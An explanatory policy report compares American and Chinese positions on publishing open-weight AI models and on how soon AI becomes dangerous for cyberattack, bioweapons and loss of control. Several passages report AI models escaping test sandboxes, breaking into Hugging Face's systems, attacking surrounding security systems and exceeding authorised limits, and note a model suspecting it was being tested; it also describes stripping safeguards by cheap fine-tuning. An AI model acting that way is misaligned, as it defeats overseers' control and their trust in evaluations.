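# How the United States and China Differ on Open AI Models and on the Time Left Before Dangerous Systems

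## What are the two countries disagreeing about?

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The two sides, including the officials who oversee these companies, disagree about how soon such models will be able to do large-scale harm and whether developers should publish the strongest ones for anyone to download. Broadly, the leading American developers mostly keep their best models on their own servers and say that danger is near, while the leading Chinese developers mostly publish theirs and say much less about when danger might arrive.

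OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most powerful models private, as Hall points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, while Chinese developers have released models openly, with great commercial success. Hall cites a Mozilla count for August 2026 in which seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese models that anyone could download.

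There are exceptions in both countries. OpenAI published a downloadable model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face (the main site for sharing such models) as American-based companies that favour publication. In China, ByteDance keeps its flagship image and video models private. Alibaba held back its strongest Qwen model earlier in 2026, then went back to publishing.

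Views on timing don't divide neatly by country either. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt is among the Americans who think their own industry is too distracted by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people at most intellectual work. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites him in describing the United States as betting on the most advanced AI and China as betting on spreading cheaper AI through factories and shops. That difference probably partly explains why people in China say less about dates. But some Chinese scientists do give them, including Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who has put AGI at around 2045, and Xi Jinping warned in July 2026 about losing control of AI.

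### What it means to publish a model

A trained AI model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and can also train it further to change its behavior.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. A closed model stays on the machines of its developer or a licensed host, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API). For a model to be open-source in the strict sense, its developer must release the training data and training code as well as the weights, so that others could rebuild it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls that degree of openness uncommon, so most of what newspapers describe as open-source AI is open-weight.

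Developers can also release a model in stages, between keeping it closed and publishing its weights. Z.ai, a Beijing start-up, first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends staged release when a model's skills could help attackers as well as defenders.

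Staging matters because the last step, publishing a model's weights, can't be undone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would have kept working even if OpenAI had stopped offering the file.

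Safeguards don't reliably survive publication either. Some sit outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and a person running the weights can leave these out. Others are refusals trained into the model, which a modest amount of further training (fine-tuning) removes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. That is an old model, and frontier models cost far more to run and retrain. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says that the most capable can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. But one skilled team can retrain a model once and share the result. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

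The most promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since a user can't reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. This defence is partial because a user can still give the model the missing information while running it, and Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering didn't work.

With a closed model, the developer can also check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It has no central way to do this once people run the weights on their own machines.

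Closed models can be misused too. Users trick them into answering forbidden questions, and researchers have stripped the safeguards from one through its developer's own fine-tuning service. It is therefore more useful to ask how much publishing a model adds to what people could already do than whether the model is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this added risk "marginal risk" and warns that small increases can add up to a large one over successive releases. Publication also helps defenders. In summer 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because the commercial American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

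### Three dangers, and the time left before each

The dangers at issue are cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The time left before each is a separate question.

Much of the worrying capability for cyberattack already exists. Anthropic used its Mythos model to find longstanding flaws in widely used software, and then gave access only to organisations it trusted. It is uncertain when somebody will publish a model that strong, and its publication wouldn't immediately cause a catastrophe. Webster points out that a skilled team with enormous computing resources used Mythos to find those flaws, and that an attacker would need the expertise and the resources as well as the weights.

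For biological and chemical weapons, the date that matters is when a model gives enough help for someone to succeed who would otherwise have failed. That is hard to observe without a disaster, so developers test models' knowledge instead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. By that measure, publishing gpt-oss-120b made nearly all of the closed model's relevant knowledge public. The test can't show whether either model could help a novice produce a working weapon.

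Loss of control can begin inside a developer's own systems before any release, as the Hugging Face break-in suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it separately from the misuse of open weights, and notes that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their internal safety work and oversight. Tse and colleagues go further and leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they find no substantial evidence that it does. Z.ai is known for publishing weights, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and a lack of evidence about such new systems is fairly weak reassurance. Tse and colleagues do promise to add the risk to their framework if evidence appears.

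If that conclusion is roughly right, how the dispute over timing relates to the dispute over open weights depends on the danger. The time left before outsiders can misuse a capability is the time until some developer first reaches it plus the time until someone publishes a model that matches it. The second interval is short because Chinese open-weight models trail the best American closed ones by only months, and this short gap is largely what alarms Americans about Chinese weights. The time left before a loss of control depends mostly on the first interval, and American developers are nearest to the end of it. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably be the first to encounter any unexpected loss of control. If Beijing's officials reason the same way, they may believe they have time to wait and watch.

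### Who speaks for each country

Neither country has a single position, and the table lists the people and bodies whose statements count most.

| Country | Who | Role |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White House | Sets national AI policy; the president deals with Xi directly |
| | Department of Commerce | Runs export controls and houses CAISI |
| | CAISI (Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | Evaluates AI models for the government, Chinese ones included |
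| | Treasury | Led trade talks with Beijing in 2025 |
| | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Build the leading closed models: GPT, Claude and Gemini |
| | Meta | Builds models and argues for open weights |
| | Nvidia | Designs the chips that most developers train on; also favours open weights |
| China | Xi Jinping | Party leader and president; his wording sets the line for everyone below |
| | CAC (Cyberspace Administration of China) | Main regulator of public AI services |
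| | MOFCOM (Ministry of Commerce) | Runs export controls |
| | NDRC (National Development and Reform Commission) | The planning ministry |
| | Ministry of State Security | Civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence |
| | TC260 | Standards committee for cybersecurity; writes AI safety standards |
| | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Start-ups that publish their main models; Moonshot's is Kimi, Z.ai's is GLM |
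| | Alibaba, Tencent | Large internet companies with their own models and cloud businesses |

Chinese ministries compete for influence over AI policy much as American departments do. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the NDRC, the CAC and the industry ministry each issued a document on international AI development or governance, and ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* describes each as staking a claim. A paper from one ministry doesn't necessarily reflect the view of the whole government.

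Unequal access to chips underlies much of what both sides say. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian still considers advanced chips and memory the binding constraint on Chinese computing power.

### How far public statements reveal belief

American companies have a financial interest in the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and cheap Chinese open-weight models undercut them. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that she found the timing of American calls to slow frontier development "very suspicious". She also thinks the companies' fears are real, as does Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute,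 who worries about the companies forming a "safety cartel".

The motives are hard to separate, as in the case of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that democracies need as large a lead over China as possible so that they have room to slow down safely. That argument leads naturally to tighter limits on Chinese developers, which would also help Anthropic's business.

Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells chips to whoever wants to run a model. Bell (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* that Huang had opposed more regulation and limits on chip sales to China. Nvidia announced his resignation in November 2026, so his earlier statements may no longer reflect the company's position.

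Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to give more weight to actions that require a sacrifice than to speeches. Anthropic presumably gave up some sales when it restricted Mythos, although a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity.

In China the larger difficulty is political. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that prominent people generally avoid expressing beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and that some repeat messages on instruction. Experts can speak with considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a position. The essay also gives a good reason to doubt that Chinese talk of AI risk is a show for foreigners: most of it is in Chinese, on domestic platforms or before domestic audiences, and isn't promoted in English. Silence is harder to interpret, because a Chinese executive who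 gives no date for AGI may think it is far off or may see no benefit in being the one to raise it. Commercial motives exist in China too. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the earliest Chinese voices on AI risk, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards.

Translation also causes confusion. In July 2026 Xi used a phrase that Bloomberg translated as encouragement for "open-source, openness, and collaboration", and some Western newspapers took it as an endorsement of open-source models. The phrase contains a fixed slogan, *kaiyuan kaifang*, literally "open source and openness", which dates from China's national AI plan of 2017, before today's language models existed. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* shows that the slogan has been applied to shared research, software, data sets and, as recently as March 2026, the design of AI chips.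 Chinese also doesn't distinguish "open-source" from "open-weight". An official can therefore repeat the slogan sincerely and still stop a company from publishing its best model.

The terms for danger are just as ambiguous. Mandarin generally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a Chinese document on "AI safety" may be mostly about hackers or censorship. "Controllable" AI can mean AI that obeys its operators, AI that the party can supervise, or AI that doesn't depend on foreign technology. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi's "loss of control" probably means AI systems that misbehave, but she doubts that this alone shows China's leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community.

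## How soon do American officials and developers expect dangerous systems?

American developers say AI with dangerous cyber capabilities already exists. Anthropic says its models can help well-resourced attackers with biological weapons but haven't reached the level that worries it most. The shortest forecasts for AI that can do AI research by itself cluster around 2028, while other experts expect human-level AI decades later or think today's methods won't produce it. The Trump administration spent 2025 dismissing the idea that AGI was near and now talks of "super intelligence", though the president still plays down the danger.

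### Cyberattack

OpenAI sorts its models by level of risk under its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability in an unreleased model, Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only in February.

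A model counts as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

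OpenAI is evaluating its own model. Its examples involve only one browser and one operating system, while the first condition requires "many" systems. The results also come from a restricted-access version of Astra that has fewer limits than the one ordinary customers get. Still, this is fairly strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the maintainers of the affected software can check the two new flaws themselves.

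Anthropic makes similar claims for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. According to company figures in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said it roughly doubled the previous Mythos's results in searching the Firefox browser for flaws. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic but has its own interest in whether the bugs are real.

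American security officials had warned about this before OpenAI's announcement. On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about frontier models. "The timeline is not years, it is months," their leaders wrote in the National Security Agency's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The American signatories were the NSA's cybersecurity director and the acting head of CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks.

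They didn't say what would happen in those months, beyond AI "fundamentally transforming" attack and defence, and reporters read the warning in two ways. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* took it to mean that AI would soon make cyber threats dramatically worse. CyberScoop took it to mean that the public would soon have hacking tools as strong as the ones companies were trying to restrict. Astra mostly supports the warning as Axios read it. Whether the warning holds as CyberScoop read it depends a lot on when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model.

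The agencies recommended ordinary precautions: patching faster, retiring unsupported systems and limiting who has access to what. They seem to have expected faster and more frequent versions of familiar attacks. Some security researchers doubted that the models added much. Axios noted in the same month that people could already find many of the bugs Mythos found without it, and that Aisle, a security firm with a competing AI product, claimed to beat it in several tests. Those doubts predate Astra and Mythos 5.2.

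### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic reports whether its models have crossed set thresholds for biological risk, rather than predicting when they will. In June 2026, it wrote in the system card for Mythos 5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model) that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either.

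The November card describes exercises in which expert teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. So it saves experts a lot of reading and computing, but is much less useful for deciding what would work.

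The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2. He complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would have met the threshold, and he doubts that this kind of test will identify a dangerous model in advance. Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel weapons during the year, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026), so successive findings of "not reached" may not refer to the same standard.

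Anthropic uses filters to keep the wrong people from getting dangerous help that its models can already give, but the filters have had gaps. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted the gap had lasted 11 months. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in September the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". This is evidence that people with relevant training use these models for worrying work, but it doesn't show whether the model's help would have been decisive.

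### AI that does AI research

An AI system that could build a better one without human help might improve faster than anyone could check it. American developers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the main way they fear losing control of AI.

Part of AI research is already automated. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the tasks. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a figure that a critic cites against the company in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

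Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross its threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz thinks no one can be confident of that given METR's estimate. The estimate was for a different internal model, so the dispute depends partly on how close that model is to Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz considers them reasonably close.

Several people and organisations have given dates for future AI developments. OpenAI set a target in a September post, *Research acceleration*. In May, The Decoder reported odds given by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. More than 20 researchers published a joint paper on 28 September, which the Brazilian magazine Exame covered. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, in April and May.

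| Who | What would have to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Jack Clark | An AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| The joint paper | AI that can automate research projects lasting months | Mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations |
| FRI's experts | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |
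| FRI's superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median) |

Much of the roughly 20-year gap arises because the entries in the second column describe different things. OpenAI's target concerns AI research, which is mostly done on computers, where a program can often check quickly whether an experiment worked. FRI's definition also covers law, management, teaching and every other desk job, and it requires a system to outperform nearly all the professionals in each. OpenAI could meet its target in 2028 and still be far from meeting FRI's definition. A company's target is also weaker evidence than a forecast, because it states what the company is trying to do.

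Definitions explain only part of the gap. Someone who thinks Clark is right would normally expect a system that improves itself to master the other occupations soon afterwards, certainly before 2050. So FRI's experts must on the whole doubt either that AI will automate its own development so soon or that this would speed up everything else very much. FRI's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't would make the median date later still. But the survey predates Astra, and FRI has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

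Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models, the technology behind all the systems above, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, disputed in September that Astra is AGI. Their views have little bearing on cyberattacks, since a model can break into a browser without having the kind of intelligence they mean.

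The term "AGI" makes these arguments worse. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared in January 2025 that the company was confident about AGI but by August was saying the term wasn't useful. David Edelman, a former White House official now at MIT, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that one could argue a form of AGI already exists.

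Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that its current models are beyond its control. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as low. It tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. OpenAI ran a comparable test after the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic admits makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

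### The administration's change of language

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, posted that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his reasoning. He wrote that pessimists had expected one model to improve itself, leave the others behind and become a "godlike superintelligence", but that the leading models were performing at similar levels, overtaking each other and specialising. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he acknowledged this could change.

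Sacks argued that no single company would pull far ahead, and that has held up fairly well, since leading American companies are still often only months apart. But his argument gave no reason to think that dangerous capabilities were far off, because several companies can reach them at about the same time.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* explains that officials under President Biden had restricted chip sales partly because they believed whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. If AGI is not imminent, the case for denying China chips weakens, and winning the race comes to mean getting the world to use American technology.

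For a while, events seemed to support the sceptics. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone, had attracted the attention of Vice President JD Vance. When one of its co-authors moved his forecast for AGI to a later date, Krishnan was annoyed at having been sold the idea, according to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

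The government's behavior changed in the summer of 2026 more than the president's rhetoric did. In June two of its agencies signed the Five Eyes warning, and the administration held up Anthropic's newest models on security grounds. Yet when Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called in September for more oversight and a slower pace, Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). That month he also told an audience by telephone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

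Three days later Trump announced that AI had a new official name. "It's not AI, it's SI," he told reporters, meaning super intelligence, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026). He probably meant this more as praise than as a claim that systems are about to surpass people, which is what it would mean coming from an AI company. In July 2025 he had complained that he couldn't stand the word "artificial" and added, "It's not artificial. It's genius," according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). The new name doesn't show that he has come to expect such systems soon.

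Trump's position shifted more substantially in November, when he became more willing to regulate AI but not much more worried about it. In an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, days after his party lost both houses of Congress, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he would work with Democrats on them. He didn't want rules that left the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He also said China has no guardrails, which is wrong because its public AI services must register before launch. According to Smartmania's Czech report *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“*, he said the risk was much less real than people in the industry claim and that the Justice Department was already handling it.

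### Do short timelines serve the companies?

Critics say talk of a race to AGI is a lobbying tool. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, add that companies use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation, although Beijing shows little sign of racing towards it. The AI Now Institute also complains that AGI is central to how these companies attract investors.

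Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

The race argument doesn't depend on short timelines, though critics are right that it is used heavily. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Trump in November 2025 that state AI laws could lose the race, Sacks and Krishnan, who had been dismissing imminent AGI, made the same case in the room, according to Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation*. A belief that dangerous systems are close can equally well support more regulation, which Sacks suspected the "doomers" of wanting. Critics therefore say the same forecasts serve opposite ends, and we can't tell from a company's interest alone which way it has skewed its forecast.

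The companies' best reply is that they have accepted delays. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back a larger run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions to that incident, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's internal research. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work, and that Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

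Anthropic's six-week delay was a real sacrifice if rivals are a few months behind, as Amodei argues. But the company had just listed on the stock market, and its shares rose 8%, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss. OpenAI's August pause followed a break-in by its own agents, after which carrying on as before would have been hard to defend. OpenAI's shelved release is probably better evidence, because the company gave up a product launch over its own test results.

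Anthropic's record is mixed. Nathan Calvin, a critic of a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, listed the company's deals for $500 billion of computing, its abandoned commitment to stop unilaterally if it couldn't make its models safe enough, and the bill itself, which would override parts of state law. In response, Amodei cited the company's delay of Mythos, its aggressive biology filters, its clash with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these involved substantial sacrifices, though he thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

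The companies' motives matter less in judging their warnings about cyberattacks than their warnings about the other dangers, because outsiders such as Mozilla can check whether a software flaw is real. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2028 this way, and OpenAI and Anthropic are raising enormous sums from investors who hope it is true.

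## How soon do Chinese officials and developers expect dangerous systems?

Chinese officials warn about dangerous AI but very rarely say when they expect it. Two Tsinghua University scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, gave the firmest near-term date in April 2026, when they and Western colleagues warned that small groups would be capable of some state-level cyberattacks within a year. Tencent's chief AI scientist thinks models will soon be able to do biological harm. The closest thing to an official Chinese estimate on loss of control, now a year old, is that it's unlikely in the near term.

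### Officials

The most authoritative Chinese warning about loss of control came from Xi Jinping in July 2026. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he said AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and called for measures to prevent loss of control, with systems for early warning and emergency response. MIRI, an American institute that studies extreme risks from AI, was collecting signs that China would cooperate, so its memo isn't a balanced sample of Chinese opinion. Xi's warning is still clear, but he didn't say when he expected dangerous systems to arrive.

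Other Chinese leaders have been just as vague about timing. AI Safety in China, a Concordia AI newsletter, reported that in January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and compared safety to the brakes that let a driver go fast. The next month the government added AI to its national emergency response plan, alongside cybersecurity and biological security. Beijing's approach seems to be roughly to prepare for an emergency without forecasting it.

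By September 2026 the CAC had warned about loss of control and the use of AI for biological harm, according to AI Safety in China. The government's arms control white paper of November 2025 had been less explicit about the biological risk. It described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", but its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber threats did not mention AI. AI Safety in China cautions against reading much into the omission, since Chinese bodies had elsewhere raised biological and nuclear risks from AI.

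Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, followed on 13 September with an article in a magazine that the CAC runs. He treated AI-assisted hacking as an existing threat. He wrote that some countries and organisations can now find flaws in computer systems and carry out sophisticated attacks, and that AI is lowering the skill and money an attacker needs. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists his other worries, including automated accounts that spread political rumours, foreign spies who use AI to gather data, and Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products.

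*China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, describes Chen's article as one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI. It says Chen sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states. Most of these risks involve things people already do with AI, so Chen had little need for a timeline. He did call for an early-warning monitoring platform and more research into where AI is heading, which may mean his ministry has no settled forecast of its own.

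The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry with a central role in AI standards and testing. In November 2025 it proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over AGI a "medium-low" priority because it judged the harm very severe but improbable in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher because, though less severe, they were already likely. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

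CAICT's ranking is weak evidence of when officials expect dangerous systems, because CAICT was deciding what regulators should work on first, which isn't quite the same as forecasting. The ranking also came before Mythos, Astra and Xi's speech, and the CAC's later warning suggests that officials have shifted their attention since.

CAICT was more worried about hacking, and its tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai supported this concern. Requests for attack code in ordinary language gave non-experts working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. CAICT rated nine of the models as medium risk and two as high. The results show that a Chinese state body had found a usable cyber capability in Chinese models by late 2025, but not that the models could do what OpenAI says of Astra, because writing attack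 code is much easier than breaking into a defended network.

TC260 also emphasises the present. In 2026 it published a 90-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the report deals mainly with problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though remedies such as limits on what an agent may do alone suggest some concern about losing control.

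### A national plan without AGI

The Chinese government's main plan for AI sets no date for AGI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. The plan covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation (Cowhig, 2026). Its targets are for how widely people and businesses adopt AI.

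Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Chinese AI* that the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. He said it treats AI like electricity or the internet, as a general technology that makes everything else more productive. An American company that expects an automated researcher by 2028 would presumably write a different plan.

The omission is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than of its forecasts. A government can promote AI in factories and hospitals while its companies work on AGI, and nothing in the plan suggests that the State Council considered when AGI would arrive and decided it was far away. Chen's article also describes AI as a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers, so adoption isn't the leadership's only interest.

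### Developers and scientists

The most direct recent warning from a Chinese developer came in November 2026 from Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher. He told a symposium in Hong Kong that the cyber capabilities of AI models, and soon their biological capabilities, would reach a level at which harm was entirely possible. He said Chinese companies, and any company that releases models openly, must take this seriously. He thinks biology may be harder to manage than hacking because legitimate work in biology is harder to separate from misuse, according to *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

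Yao Shunyu was talking about models in general, and Tencent says its own haven't reached that point. Days earlier, it had released its new flagship model, Hy4. Tencent said it had removed data on exploiting software flaws from the training material, and that Hy4's biological ability was well below Tencent's own threshold for high risk. According to Inc. Russia, Hy4 can't turn its basic knowledge of biology into practical instructions for synthesis. These claims come from a company promoting a new product, and outsiders would need to test them.

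Yao Shunyu's view on biology is fairly close to Anthropic's. A report that Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba presented at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen also warned of high risks to public health from AI that can design pathogens, according to Inc. Russia.

The joint statement from April is more specific about timing. Yao and Zhang had met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others at the Royal Society in London for the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety, a series the four founded. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the text in Chinese and English. The participants expected that, on current trends, groups and individuals with very few resources would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". They thought some damage was now likely because governments had been slow to prepare.

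They expected biological misuse to come later but "not far behind", and said AI might give more people dangerous biological capabilities "in the near future". They also listed loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems among the broader risks ahead, but gave no date for it. This is the same order as in most American accounts.

Western scientists helped write this forecast and Western organisations convened the meeting, so it is not purely Chinese. But Yao and Zhang are two of China's most prominent computer scientists. Zhang's institute also published the full statement in Chinese on its website, so he was evidently content for a Chinese audience to read it.

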